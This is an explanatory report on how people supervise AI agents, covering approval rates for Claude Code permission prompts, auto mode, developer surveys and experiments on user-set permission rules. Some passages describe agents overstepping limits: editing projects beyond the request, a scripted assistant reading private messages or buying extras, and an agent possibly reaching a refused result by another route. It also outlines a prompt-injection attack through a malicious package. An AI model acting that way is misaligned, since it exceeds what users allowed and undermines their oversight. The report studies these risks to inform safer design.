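In everyday use, people approve almost every permission prompt. Anthropic reported in March 2026 that Claude Code users approved 93% of prompts, and its August article put the rate at 97%. Anthropic does not explain the increase. Users may have become less careful, but the agent may also have proposed fewer bad commands, or the mix of users and prompts may have changed.

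Anthropic accepts that most prompts are probably for safe, routine commands, but it argues that a rate this high suggests many people approve by reflex. That conclusion does not follow from the rate alone. The table shows how four hypothetical people might answer 1,000 prompts, ten of which are dangerous.

| How the person answers | Dangerous commands approved | Approval rate |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses exactly the ten dangerous commands | 0 | 99% |
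| Approves everything | 10 | 100% |
| Refuses the ten dangerous commands and 20 harmless ones | 0 | 97% |
| Refuses 30 harmless commands and none of the dangerous ones | 10 | 97% |

A perfect reviewer would approve more often than the average Claude Code user does. The last two people approve at the same rate as that user, although one stops every dangerous command and the other stops none.

Ten in 1,000 is only an illustration. For a rough comparison, *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (Anthropic, 2026) estimated that 0.8% of the actions in a sample from Anthropic's public API, which other companies use to build on its models, were irreversible. Some irreversible actions are what the user wants, such as sending an email to a customer, and some reversible ones can still do harm. The estimate also relies on Claude's judgment of each action and covers many kinds of agent, so it can't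 be used as the rate of dangerous prompts in Claude Code.

Users refuse 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval, compared with 3% of permission prompts. Anthropic takes this as a sign that users examine plans more closely. That is plausible, because a plan is written in ordinary language and concerns the result the user cares about. But a plan also gives people more to disagree with, and someone may reject a harmless one because they prefer a different design. Still, the 39% refusal rate shows that Claude Code users as a group do not simply accept whatever the tool presents.

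### How users turn prompts off

As of June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written their own allow rule for shell commands, which reduces the number of prompts they see. Anthropic reports that the share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

Many of these rules are broad. Anthropic says that 5% of users allow any shell command. Another 43% allow every command for an interpreter, a program such as Python or Node that runs whatever code it receives, which in practice permits nearly as much. Anthropic does not make clear whether these are percentages of all active users or only of those with rules. In the first case, nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a broad one, and in the second, about a quarter of active users have a broad rule. Either way, many people who have not turned prompts off have removed much of their protection.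 Auto mode suspends these rules, but they apply again when the user switches to another mode.

Anthropic found that 62% of users had either used bypass permissions mode or clicked "don't ask again" for a shell command. Bypassing permissions removes nearly all prompts, while clicking "don't ask again" for a command that runs the project's tests is a reasonable way to avoid needless ones. The figure also includes people who did either only once, so it does not mean that 62% regularly work without checks.

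The clearest sign that people avoid prompts is that 25% of interactive sessions start in bypass permissions mode. This is a share of sessions, so frequent users count more than occasional ones. Some of these sessions may run in a container, where Anthropic considers the mode acceptable, but the company gives no breakdown. Outside a container, auto mode's reviewing model should be compared with no review at all, so it can be an improvement without outperforming a careful person.

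These choices also affect what the 97% approval rate measures, because it covers only the prompts that people still see. Actions that run in bypass mode or under an allow rule aren't counted, however dangerous they are. Allow rules for routine commands should make unusual commands a larger share of the remaining prompts, which gives people more reason to read them, but people still approve nearly all of them.

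### Experienced users approve less and interrupt more

Anthropic's February study of agent autonomy found that people let Claude Code run without any manual approval more often as they gained experience. Among people who had signed up since 19 September 2025, those with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and the share rose to over 40% by 750 sessions. The study predates auto mode, so these users were not handing approval to that mode's reviewing model.

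More experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with about ten sessions. A turn lasts from when the agent starts working until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching the work and stepping in when necessary. *The human in the loop illusion*, from the newsletter Resilient Cyber, cites these patterns to argue that the data are more nuanced than "nobody reviews anything".

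Other explanations are less flattering. Claude Code asked for approval by default at the time, so new users got prompts without choosing them. They could also refuse a bad command at the prompt, which left them less reason to interrupt. Anthropic acknowledges both points and adds that experienced users may give the agent harder tasks, which need more input. People who reach 750 sessions within a few months are unusually heavy users and may have worked differently from the start.

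Anthropic describes the rise in automatic approval as a gradual build-up of trust, but some of it may be weariness, and the usage records look the same in either case. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It? (2026)*, a study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure.

People seem to interrupt mostly to steer the work. In a sample of 500,000 interruptions, the most common reason, at 32%, was to supply missing technical context or a correction. Another 17% occurred because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. In 7%, people wanted to do the next step themselves. Some corrections may have prevented damage, but Anthropic did not report that as a separate reason. Claude sorted the interruptions into these groups, and privacy rules kept the researchers from checking the sessions by hand.

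An interruption protects files only if it comes in time, and a command can delete a folder in less than a second. The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, which is short enough to watch. But the longest 0.1% of turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026, and few people would watch a terminal for that long.

People seem to supervise less closely on more complex tasks. In the API sample, Claude classified 87% of actions on the simplest tasks as having some human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones. Both figures are probably too high, because Claude sometimes identified human involvement where there was none. Approving every step also becomes less practical when a task has hundreds of steps.

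The agent provides another check when it stops to ask a question. Claude Code did this more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest ones. About 11% of its stops were requests for approval or confirmation before an action. Anthropic warns that the agent may ask unnecessary questions or fail to stop at the right moment. The harness enforces permission prompts, but these questions depend on the model detecting when one is needed.

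Anthropic uses the study to argue against regulations that would require a person to approve every action. The company has a commercial interest in that conclusion, but its later experiment offers some support for the claim that such approvals can add work without adding much safety. Neither the study nor the experiment measured how many dangerous actions people prevent by watching and interrupting, so there is no comparable evidence that this form of supervision works better.

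### Harm in flagged sessions

The experiment's commands never ran, so to compare actual harm, Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety system had flagged for review. The company included only sessions from accounts that had agreed to let it use their data for training and analysis.

A model graded each session on two scales from 0 to 10. One measured the severity of the harm: a reversible change to local files scored 0, deleting records from a live database scored 7, and irreversible harm to a whole company, such as leaking all its source code, scored 10. The other measured how explicitly the user had asked for the action, so that Anthropic could separate unintended harm from harm the user had requested.

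Among the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3% contained an unrequested action with a harm score of 7 or more. The rate for auto mode was 2.4%. Auto mode also had the lower rate at every other severity level that Anthropic tested.

This comparison is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own modes. Auto mode was still optional, and Anthropic had advised people to review actions on important systems themselves. Users who followed that advice would have put their riskiest work into the manual group. The Gusto engineer described earlier, for example, leaves auto mode when he works on systems that customers depend on. A mistake there is more likely to score 7 than the same mistake in a personal project. But auto mode also allows longer runs, which give the agent more chances to cause harm. This could bias the comparison in the opposite direction, so a fair comparison might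 favour auto mode by more than the published figures do.

Counting only flagged sessions could also make the two modes' rates differ when they do equal harm. Suppose people ran 100,000 sessions in each mode, and 63 in each group caused serious unintended harm. If the safety system flagged 1,000 manual sessions and 2,625 auto mode sessions, including all the harmful ones, the rates would be 6.3% and 2.4%. The system might flag more auto mode sessions if, for example, it also flagged those in which auto mode had blocked a dangerous attempt. Anthropic does not say what triggered a flag, how many sessions it examined or what share of all sessions they were.

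The grades are also uncertain, because a model has to infer from the record of a session what the user wanted and how much damage an action did. The results are consistent with auto mode preventing harm, but they cannot show how much of the difference it caused. A better test would randomly assign willing users to one mode or the other and count harm across all their sessions.

Anthropic's productivity claim has the same weakness. The company says that among Team and Enterprise customers who adopted auto mode, users of the mode complete about 25% more pull requests. Teams that chose it may already have had the most work suited to an agent.

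### Criticism of the new default

Willison responded the day after Anthropic published its results. He accepted that people tire of confirming actions and that auto mode is a better solution than asking them constantly. But he pointed out that the model had let through 11% of the dangerous commands, and he asked for more independent confirmation of Anthropic's results on prompt injection.

Willison's main concern was an attack that looks like part of the user's task. In his example, a software package comes with instructions to download model files before running its tests, but the download program instead steals all the data it can reach. A user who asked the agent to run the tests might well expect a download first, and the command would give little sign of the theft. Willison doubted that any version of auto mode could prevent this. He preferred to run agents without access to data or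 tools that could cause harm if someone misled the agents.

At a public event a few weeks earlier, Cat Wu, who works on Claude Code at Anthropic, told Willison that the company had "pretty much mitigated every attack" and that the risk from prompt injection was far lower than with an average human reviewer. The 720 failed attacks described in the previous section support her for the scenarios tested, but they do not establish that she was right about every attack. The experiment with 1,053 testers did not measure prompt injection.

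*Auto mode di Claude Code*, a harsher article on the Italian technology site Punto Informatico, called the new default a dangerous choice in its headline and warned of potentially disastrous consequences if prompt injection attacks increase. It relied on Willison's objections and added no test of its own. The headline goes further than Willison did, since he criticised the strength of the evidence but still considered auto mode an improvement on constant prompts.

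Anthropic does not appear to have responded publicly to Willison's example of the malicious package. It did recommend in its original article that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves. Its own experiment suggests that this will help only if people read the commands much more carefully than the testers did.

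## How developers say they approve agent actions

Anthropic's records show that users approve almost every prompt, but they don't show how closely users review the prompts first. Wu and colleagues asked 203 people who use coding agents about this, and 64% said they often approved at least one kind of action without close review.

### Who answered the survey

The researchers recruited people over five weeks in August and September 2026. They started with social media posts and referrals, mostly on LinkedIn, and then used Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in research. Participants could receive six dollars.

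The researchers kept 203 of 583 submissions. They removed 122 for reasons such as missing answers, failed attention checks and duplicates, and another 251 because the person had spent less than 13 minutes on a questionnaire designed to take at least 20. They then read the suspicious responses among the rest and removed seven more. One contained an answer that began "A strong survey response would be:", which looks like text from a chatbot.

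About a quarter of the social media submissions passed screening, compared with most of those from Prolific. The screening may have been strict enough to remove some honest people who answered quickly, and it may still have missed some fake answers. But the main results pointed in the same direction in both groups, so fake answers are unlikely to explain all of them.

The participants did not represent developers as a whole, since half used agents every day and 79% used Claude Code. They described their habits from memory and may have overstated their caution, so the true share could be higher than 64%. The researchers did not ask about allow rules, and Anthropic had made auto mode the default in August, so two people who gave the same answer may have been seeing very different prompts.

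### Code review and action approval

The survey covered seven kinds of action. People were most careful about letting agents read secrets or other sensitive files, but 21% still often approved this without close review. They were least careful about letting agents use the internet, outside services or connected tools, which 36% often approved without close review. The other kinds included access to personal or confidential data, changes to deployment or production settings, and destructive or privileged commands.

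The 64% covers more than one habit. It represents 130 people, and at most 73 of them were among the 36% who often approved internet access without close review. At least 57 people therefore reported doing so only for other kinds of action. The total also counts someone who approves requests to read online documentation without close review the same as someone who does so for commands that delete data. Wu and colleagues accept that a quick approval can be reasonable for a familiar, low-risk action.

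The table compares groups of respondents.

| Group | Often approved at least one kind of action without close review |
|---|---|
| Carefully review most or all of the agent's code | 61% (64 of 105) |
| Review less of the code carefully | 67% (65 of 97) |
| Know of a security or privacy incident or concerning practice involving agents | 70% (103 of 147) |
| Know of none | 43% (20 of 46) |

The difference between the first two groups is not statistically significant (p = 0.38). With groups of this size, careful code reviewers could be from about 19 percentage points less likely to approve without close review to 7 points more likely, so the survey does not rule out a link between the two habits. It does show that many people who read an agent's code carefully give at least some of its actions much less attention.

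People who reviewed code by inspecting diffs, which show line by line what has changed in a file, less often approved four kinds of action without close review: reading secrets, using personal or confidential data, changing production settings, and running destructive or privileged commands. Wu and colleagues suggest this is because a diff gives people something concrete to check. This explanation makes sense for a change to a settings file, but a diff cannot show in advance what a destructive command will do. People who inspect diffs may simply be more careful in general, or better at reading technical detail.

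Developers who gave their agents more autonomy tended to approve more actions without close review, and they were no more likely to use safeguards such as restricted access. This gives a cautious team a reason not to leave permission settings to each developer. Differences between developers explained 27.6% of the variation in autonomy, compared with 2.1% for differences between activities such as testing and planning.

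### Why people who know the risks may look less closely

People who knew of an incident or concerning practice were more likely to say they often approved something without close review. In this group, 103 said they did and 44 said they did not, which gives odds of about 2.3 to 1. Among people who knew of none, the odds were about 0.8 to 1, or about a third as high.

Heavy users may both hear about more incidents and tire of more prompts, which could explain the association. After Wu and colleagues adjusted for how often and how long people had used agents, and for how they had been recruited, the odds were still 2.76 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.32 to 5.78). That adjustment does not account for the number of prompts a person answers. Of two people who have used an agent daily for a year, one may see five prompts a day and the other two hundred.

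Informed users might instead focus on watching the agent and stopping it when necessary, as Anthropic's usage records suggested experienced users do. In the survey, 57% said they watched the output and intervened when needed. However, they mostly intervened to correct the agent's work. The most common reason, at 65%, was that the agent had misunderstood the task or gone in the wrong direction, while 34% had intervened because it was about to run a risky or destructive command.

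*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026) reports on interviews with 17 developers who used agents regularly, and found that they rarely watched the agents in real time. The interviews took place in the summer of 2025. Twelve of the developers worked at the researchers' company, so habits elsewhere may differ.

Risk tolerance could also produce the association. *You Shall Not Pass!* (2026), a survey of 448 developers, found that risk tolerance affects how much autonomy people accept. Someone comfortable with risk might use agents for more kinds of work, see more go wrong and still approve requests quickly. Wu and colleagues did not adjust for risk tolerance.

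Developers' approval habits could even affect their awareness, rather than the reverse. The awareness question covered concerning practices as well as serious incidents, including agent-written code that contained passwords or other secrets. People who approve actions without looking may run into more of these problems and so become aware of them.

The two groups may also mean different things by "close review". A quick glance might count for someone who has never heard of an incident, but not for someone who knows how much a command can hide. If so, the 43% group could be just as careless as the other without realising it.

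The survey is not enough to distinguish between these explanations because each person answered once and nobody observed what they did. Researchers would need to count the permission prompts people receive, record how people examine them, and follow the same people before and after they learn of an incident. The comparison group also had only 46 people.

Although 62% of respondents were very or extremely concerned about unsafe commands, respondents with greater concerns about risk were no more likely to use safeguards. The 65 respondents who worked on systems where a failure could cause physical, medical or operational harm approved six of the seven kinds of action without close review more often than other respondents did.

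### How practitioners picture an agent's work

*Let the Agent Do It?*, published in October 2026, helps explain such answers. Its researchers interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August, half of them in Sweden, and then surveyed 115. Eight survey respondents said they had not noticed agents asking for permission, so only the other 107 answered the questions about it. The researchers recruited unpaid volunteers, partly through their own contacts, and took most of the survey's answer options from the interviews. The survey's percentages show whether a wider group recognised the same habits, but they do not estimate how common those habits are among all developers.

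Seventy-three per cent of survey respondents said they fully understood their agents' behaviour, and only one person said they did not understand it at all. Yet 62.6% said they sometimes doubted whether agents' actions matched what the agents reported doing. At least 41 people must have given both answers.

The interviews suggest that when people said they understood the tool, they often meant that they understood what they could see, such as changed files and the agent's final answer. They were less sure how the tool decided what to do, when it would ask for permission or where their data went. One described understanding "only observable things". Another could not tell what subagents were doing or which instructions they had received.

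Developers gain much of their understanding of an agent after it has acted. In the survey, 73.9% reviewed the agent's changes by hand and 67.0% checked its logs or the reasoning it displayed. These reviews can help them learn what a tool tends to do, but to answer a permission prompt they have to predict what it will do. One interviewee approved an action and then watched the agent do something other than what they had expected.

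### What people allow, and for how long

Developers can't fully predict an action's effects, so they judge it by signs such as its type, how much it could affect and whether it fits the task. The table lists their most common answers.

| Request or circumstance | What people said | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Read-only access | More likely to allow it | 98.1% |
| Agent works in an isolated environment | More likely to allow a request | 82.2% |
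| Access has clear limits | More likely to allow it | 81.3% |
| Deleting files | Less likely to allow it | 69.2% |
| Request does not fit the task | Less likely to allow it | 67.3% |
| Access to sensitive data | Would never allow it | 61.7% |
| Access to email or other personal information | Would never allow it | 58.9% |
| Administrator privileges | Would never allow them | 56.1% |

These rules of thumb are sensible but can conflict. Nearly everyone found read-only commands reassuring, and most people said they would never allow a command that exposes sensitive data, but a command that prints an SSH key is both. Someone who judges the request by its type could approve a command they meant to forbid. Under Codex's default settings, they may not see a prompt at all.

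An agent can also stay within its permissions and still do more than the person wanted. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace and asked it to change one project, but it changed others too. Another found that an agent with full permission had created extra files and edited the project's introductory page.

Developers differed on how long an approval should last. In the survey, 22.4% refused blanket permission and preferred to be asked each time. Some interviewees granted it but kept certain commands, credentials or sensitive code off-limits. One sometimes bypassed permissions from the start because, he said, an agent that asks every ten seconds defeats the purpose of working faster.

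Fatigue can influence this choice. A third of respondents said they had become less careful about permission requests over time, and one interviewee stopped caring once the requests looked similar. The researchers conclude that a tool should not treat repeated approval as proof that someone wants automatic approval. The same caution applies to rules people create by clicking "don't ask again".

### When people stop reading and watching

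In the survey, 47.7% said they read permission requests carefully, 33.6% skimmed them and 20.6% approved them by default. People could choose more than one answer. Some looked only at part of a request, with 31.8% checking the named file and 25.2% focusing on the command or its title. On another question, 70.1% said they paid close attention to permissions, which shows how much self-reported care can depend on the question.

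Developers usually look more closely when a request seems dangerous or surprising. About three quarters said they checked more carefully when an agent asked to write, delete or gain higher privileges, and 63.6% said they did so when a request was unexpected. This extra care would help with the disk-space command if the person noticed `-delete`, but much less with a routine build that runs hostile code.

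After approving an action, 69.2% of developers said they sometimes interrupted or redirected the agent, but 40.2% said they sometimes let it run with little monitoring. Developers watched a tool less closely as they came to trust it, and for 31.8% a record of reliable work was enough to reduce their attention. Deadlines also reduced attention. One interviewee with three hours to deliver something described generating the code, testing it and shipping it without reading anything.

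Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026), a report on the site's April survey, describes agents at work as mostly "monitored", but monitoring can involve little attention. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, developers who looked at an agent's reasoning often only glanced at it. They noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as an unusually long run. The researchers suspect that developers saw little need to watch because they had divided the work into small, quick tasks. That may be reasonable for code that someone will review later, but a small task can still include a command with permanent effects.

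### Approving without understanding

The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* paid more attention to whether a command fit the request than to what it would do. They often inferred its effects from the kind of action or from past experience, so they could approve a command based on a guess about its effects even after reading the prompt.

Some people knowingly accept that gap. Several interviewees paid less attention when the agent worked in a sandbox or another controlled environment, and some trusted tools whose activity they could not fully follow. Relying on a sandbox is reasonable if its limits cover everything the person wants to protect. Relying on a tool's good record is less safe, because past success with routine edits is weak evidence about an unfamiliar command.

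Time pressure also matters. Half the respondents in the survey by Wu and colleagues agreed that they sometimes approved agent-written code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. People who found approval requests and other interruptions more mentally demanding were somewhat more likely to agree. The question was about code rather than commands, but a blocked command can force a similar choice between delaying the work to investigate and approving the command to move on.

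Developers can also be unsure what an agent has done after they refuse a request. One interviewee in *Let the Agent Do It?* refused several requests while debugging with Codex. The agent eventually stopped asking but kept working, and he couldn't tell whether it had found a harmless alternative or had reached the same result in a way he had meant to forbid. Refusing one command does not show whether the person objects to that command or to the whole approach. *Let the Agent Do It?* recommends that tools let people specify which they mean, for example by letting them forbid any action that requires a password instead of only refusing to let the agent open one password file.

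### What would persuade people to give agents more freedom

Wu and colleagues asked people what would make them willing to grant more autonomy and sorted 175 open-ended answers into four categories. An answer could belong to more than one category.

| What people wanted | What it means | Share of answers |
|---|---|---|
| Reliable agents | They do the work correctly and check it | 66% |
| Observable agents | They show what they do and why, and ask instead of guessing | 35% |
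| Bounded agents | They work within permissions and other limits | 34% |
| Reversible agents | People can undo or contain their mistakes | 19% |

At least one of the last three appeared in 59% of the answers. People raised limits and visibility less often when the researchers asked them to name one thing to fix or add, perhaps because having only one choice led them to pick reliability. The question about autonomy seems to have made them think about what happens when a usually reliable agent fails.

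Reliability alone would not have prevented the loss of the tax documents, because the command worked as written. Better reliability could also make the remaining mistakes harder to catch. Wu and colleagues cite Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 paper *Ironies of Automation*, which pointed out that people get less practice handling failures as they become rarer.

Many people want to see more of what agents do, but more information may not help unless it is easy to use. In *Let the Agent Do It?*, 57.9% wanted a lasting record of the agent's activity, while 42.1% already reduced or skipped their review of its reasoning because of time, fatigue or too much information. In Wu and colleagues' survey, only 20% of respondents logged or audited agent actions. One respondent wanted the agent to explain its changes clearly before asking for approval, and the researchers propose prompts that list the files an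 action will touch and what will happen to them. They hypothesize that these prompts would improve decisions, but this needs testing because a preview might only make people more confident.

Clearer limits on agents would reduce how much people have to watch them. In the other survey, 56.1% of respondents wanted finer control over permissions or resources, and one wanted to restrict agents to chosen folders and tools so they wouldn't need constant attention.

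Reversibility was the least common request, although being able to undo an action helps even when someone has approved it without reading it. Several interviewees already considered whether they could recover from a mistake, and one relied on backups and Git. *Let the Agent Do It?* suggests that prompts show whether an action can be undone and how, with stronger warnings when it cannot. A warning that files will be permanently deleted might stop even someone who skims the rest of the prompt.

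## Permission rules set by people who do not program

Most studies of AI agents so far have involved people who write or test software. Assistants that handle email, travel, payments and personal files need permission rules too, and many of their users could not write one for a command such as `git push`, though they could probably say whether an assistant may spend their money. In August 2026, Ting Yan tested rules like the one about spending with 113 people who do not work in software. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* reports that people who set rules in advance stopped less overreach than people who approved each action as it came up.

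### A simulated day

Yan recruited US residents through UserTesting, a company that pays people to try out products. Each person supervised an AI assistant through the same scripted day, in a session averaging about 11 minutes. The assistant sorted out the person's inbox and calendar, got them to the airport and finished their travel plans. Eleven of its 18 actions were necessary for those tasks, such as booking a $35 ride to the airport. The other seven were overreach, such as buying a $25 lounge pass or posting publicly that the person was travelling. In the script, the assistant overreached while trying to help, not because of an attacker.

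| Group | What happened when the assistant wanted to act |
|---|---|
| Approval (34 people) | The person allowed or refused every action |
| Model (44 people) | A model let some actions run and sent the rest to the person |
| Rules (35 people) | The person's own rules let the action run, blocked it or sent it to them |

People in the rules group first chose a rule for each of four categories: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and accessing private information. The choices were "Do it automatically", "Ask me first" and "Never". Yan had assigned the actions to categories beforehand. Five actions, such as looking up the travel time to the airport, belonged to no category and ran without a prompt.

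The model in the second group could let an action run or send it to the person, but it could not block it. This made it closer to GitHub's assisted permissions for Copilot than to Claude Code's auto mode, where the model can block actions. Yan had the model judge all 18 actions before the study began. It let eight run and sent ten to the person, including all seven cases of overreach.

### One action in each group

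In the evening, the assistant asked to read each person's private messages, which none of the day's tasks required. Everyone in the approval group saw a prompt, and 12 of 34 people allowed it. In the model group, the model passed the request on to the person, and 19 of 44 allowed it.

In the rules group, the outcome depended on what each person had chosen for private information. Two people had chosen "Do it automatically", so the assistant read their messages without asking. Ten had chosen "Never", so the system blocked the action. The other 23 had chosen "Ask me first". They saw the same description of the action as everyone else, and 17 of them allowed it.

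The assistant read the messages of 19 of the 35 people in the rules group (54%), compared with 35% in the approval group and 43% in the model group. All ten "Never" rules worked, but the people who had kept the decision for themselves approved so often that the rules group still did worst.

### Why the rules group blocked less

The same thing happened across the whole day.

| | Approval | Model | Rules |
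|---|---|---|---|
| Overreach blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18.0 | 10.0 | 10.9 |
| Average time spent on permissions | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

In Yan's adjusted comparison, the rules group blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than the approval group (95% confidence interval 8.1 to 32.1) and 14.5 points less than the model group (3.2 to 25.8). Over the day, the rules group therefore had about 1.4 more unrequested actions per person than the approval group. The approval group blocked more overreach while still letting 94.1% of the necessary actions run.

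The rules allowed little overreach. Participants chose "Ask me first" for 114 of their 140 rules, "Never" for 16 and "Do it automatically" for 10. The assistant could have overreached in seven cases for each of the 35 participants, or 245 cases in total.

| Rule that applied | Cases of overreach | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Do it automatically | 15 | All ran |
| Never | 31 | All blocked |
| Ask me first | 199 | The person approved 133 and refused 66 |

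Of the 148 actions that ran, people had approved 133 at a prompt. They approved 66.8% of the prompts for overreach, compared with 40.3% in the approval group. If they had refused as often as the approval group, they would have blocked about 61% of all overreach, slightly more than that group did.

Some of the gap between those approval rates arose because people who strongly objected to an action could block it with "Never", which left the prompts to people who were more willing to allow it. But this cannot explain why more overreaching actions ran in total, because actions stopped by a "Never" rule also count as blocked.

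Haste does not obviously explain this either. The rules group spent about nine seconds on each prompt and the approval group about eight, although the approval group's average includes the five simple actions that the rules group never had to consider. Perhaps setting the rules made people feel that they had already dealt with the risk, but this is a guess, because Yan did not ask participants for their reasons.

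People sometimes approved actions they had earlier said an assistant should never take. Before the simulated day, everyone answered eight questions about similar situations, such as whether an assistant should read their private messages without being asked. In the rules group, 56 of the later prompts concerned overreach that the person had said an assistant should never commit, and people approved 24 of them. Some may have changed their minds for good reasons once they saw the particular case, but an "Ask me first" rule let them approve the action regardless of their earlier answer.

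### When one category covers good and bad actions

The ride to the airport and the lounge pass both fall under spending money. A person who chooses "Never" gets no ride, and a person who chooses "Do it automatically" buys a pass they did not request. "Ask me first" is a sensible answer for a category that includes both wanted and unwanted actions. Answers to the earlier questions, which gave two examples from each category, support this explanation. In 66 cases, someone answered the two examples differently, and in 53 of those they went on to choose "Ask me first" for the category.

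Broad categories are only part of the explanation. Both actions in the private information category were overreach, so "Never" would have stopped them without blocking anything useful. Still, 23 of 35 people chose "Ask me first". They could not know what the assistant would try to do later, and an assistant barred from looking at private data could well be useless on another day.

Prompts per participant fell from 18.0 to 10.9, but the participants' own rules removed only about two of these. The other five were for actions outside the four categories, which nobody in the group had to approve. Total time fell by an estimated 13 seconds, with a confidence interval from a saving of 46 seconds to an increase of 21 seconds. Setting the rules seems to have taken about half a minute, and since people would do that only once, the saving might grow over a longer period.

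### How much weight the experiment can bear

No real money or messages were at stake, and some participants may have approved actions they would refuse in real life. Yan also defines overreach by what the task required, whether or not the person minded the action. One of the seven actions was a phone call to the airport to confirm the flight. Between 84% and 100% of the people who saw that prompt approved it, presumably because it seemed helpful. But the phone call does not explain the result, since without it people still approved 32% of the prompts for overreach in the approval group, 40% in the model group and 61% in the rules group.

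The groups were not fully random, because Yan first assigned people to all three at random but then recruited more people only for the rules group, which had too few. Among the randomly assigned participants, only 16 had set rules, but the gaps were larger, at 25.0 points below the approval group and 19.0 below the model group. In the full sample, the difference from the approval group remained statistically significant after a strict correction for multiple comparisons, but the difference from the model group did not (p = 0.068).

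The three arrangements also differed in several ways, including when people decided and how many actions each decision covered. The experiment therefore compares whole designs and cannot show that writing their own rules makes people less careful. It appears in a preprint by a single author without institutional backing, and another team should repeat the experiment before anyone relies on the exact figures.

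Anthropic's experiment with testers did not settle whether people do better when a model sends them only the doubtful requests, and the model group offers some evidence on this. People in this group saw ten prompts instead of 18, and seven of the ten were overreach, yet they approved slightly more overreach than the approval group did. The difference is small enough to be chance, but there is no sign that fewer prompts made people stricter. If the model had blocked the ten actions instead of asking about them, it would have stopped all the overreach, but also three necessary actions, including the ride to the airport.

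### Sorting tools by their consequences

In the experiment, Yan assigned each action to a category. A real assistant would have to do this itself for tools it had never encountered. Many assistants connect to outside services through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way for a program to offer tools to an AI model. The developer supplies each tool's name, description and list of accepted inputs.

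Yan built a program that sits between the assistant and these tools. A model reads the developer's text and labels the tool by what it can do, such as delete, send or spend, and by whether it handles sensitive data. The program then applies the user's rule for that kind of action. If several rules match, it applies the strictest one.

Yan tested the model's labels against those of three people who had independently labelled 120 tools. On the 100 tools not used to develop the model's instructions, the model identified the main type of action for 90.0% and the complete set of actions for 69.0%. Yan had deliberately included ambiguous and high-risk tools, so the model might do better on an ordinary selection.

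Some of these mistakes would undermine a rule. In a simulation where the user forbade one type of action at a time, the program allowed 14% of the tools of that type and blocked 4% of the others. Asking the user about uncertain cases reduced the share wrongly allowed to 11% but raised the share wrongly blocked to 7%. Asking did not help more because the model was usually confident when it was wrong.

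The program labels a tool when the assistant first discovers it and does not check the details of each request, so a tool that can both tidy and empty a folder gets the same labels whichever it is about to do. A dishonest developer could also describe a dangerous tool as harmless, a risk that Yan did not test. Yan concludes that the labels should support firmer controls rather than replace them.

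### Predicting what a person would choose

An assistant could instead learn from a person's past decisions and stop asking about similar ones. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025) explored this for sharing personal data in *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents*. They asked 205 people in the United States to train an imaginary assistant by answering questions about 20 tasks. For each piece of data a tool requested, such as a Social Security number for a tax program, people could choose to share it always, share it this time, refuse it this time or never share it.

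On average, they gave a permanent answer to about 45% of requests for data that the task needed (33.8% "always" and 10.7% "never"). In Yan's experiment, only 18.6% of the rules settled anything in advance. The studies differ too much for a direct comparison, but people may find it easier to commit to a rule about one tool and one piece of data than to a rule about all spending. Answers also varied by subject, with people choosing "always" for 55.6% of requests about entertainment and 22.2% of those about money.

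Five of the 20 tasks included requests for data that the tool did not need. Every question included a warning about this, but 97% of participants shared something unnecessary at least once. When they mistakenly believed a tool needed the data, they shared it about 78% of the time, and 30% of the time they chose to always share it.

Wu, Yang and colleagues then built a system that combined two methods to predict people's answers. A language model received a person's earlier decisions, age group, education and attitudes to privacy. A second program looked for people who had made similar decisions, much as an online shop does to recommend products, and passed its most confident predictions to the language model.

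The combined system predicted 85.1% of answers correctly. People had agreed to share in 69.3% of the test cases, so a program that always answered "share" would have been right that often. With no past decisions to learn from, the system was right 66.9% of the time, slightly worse than always sharing. Past decisions on one to four tasks raised its accuracy to 77.7%.

The system would have shared 15.2% of the items that people had said never to share and withheld 14.8% of those they had said always to share. It was least accurate where a mistake could do the most harm, with 59.1% accuracy for payment details compared with 95.5% for travel destinations. People also disagreed much more about payment details.

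When the researchers kept only the system's most confident predictions, accuracy rose to 94.4%, but these covered only 25.9% of requests. The user would have to answer the rest. The test also left out every case where someone wanted to be asked again next time. In real use, the assistant would first have to recognise those cases, and the study does not show how well it could.

### When the past choice was a mistake

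These tests counted a prediction as correct if it matched the person's answer, whether or not the answer was wise. A system that had learned perfectly from someone who always shares unnecessary data would keep sharing it, without showing the prompts that might make the person reconsider. *Let the Agent Do It?* raises this objection to prediction in general, because developers in that study had approved requests out of fatigue or haste.

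Wu, Yang and colleagues reduced the problem by learning only from "always" and "never" answers, which people are more likely to have thought about than a one-off approval. They also began with questions about privacy to make participants think carefully. A system trained on careful answers might protect people when they are tired or in a hurry by applying decisions they made while paying attention. A commercial assistant that learned from everyday clicks would not have that advantage.

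*Can LLMs Make (Personalized) Access Control Decisions?* (Groschupp, Lain and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that people's first choices are a poor guide to what they want. The researchers asked 307 phone users to describe their attitude to sharing data in their own words and then to decide on permission requests from apps. A language model used each person's description to decide on the same requests. The researchers showed people some of the model's decisions, with the reasons it gave, and asked whether they agreed.

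In 611 of these cases, the person and the model disagreed about whether to allow a request. On reflection, people sided with the model in 49% of them and against it in 42%, and were unsure about the rest. They were much more likely to accept a stricter decision than a looser one. They accepted the model's refusal 60% of the time when they had allowed the request without limiting it to one use, and accepted its decision to allow a request they had refused 27% of the time.

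A system that predicted every first choice correctly would have repeated many decisions that people were willing to change. However, people saw the model's reasons before they answered, and Groschupp and colleagues could not tell whether those reasons were right or merely persuasive.

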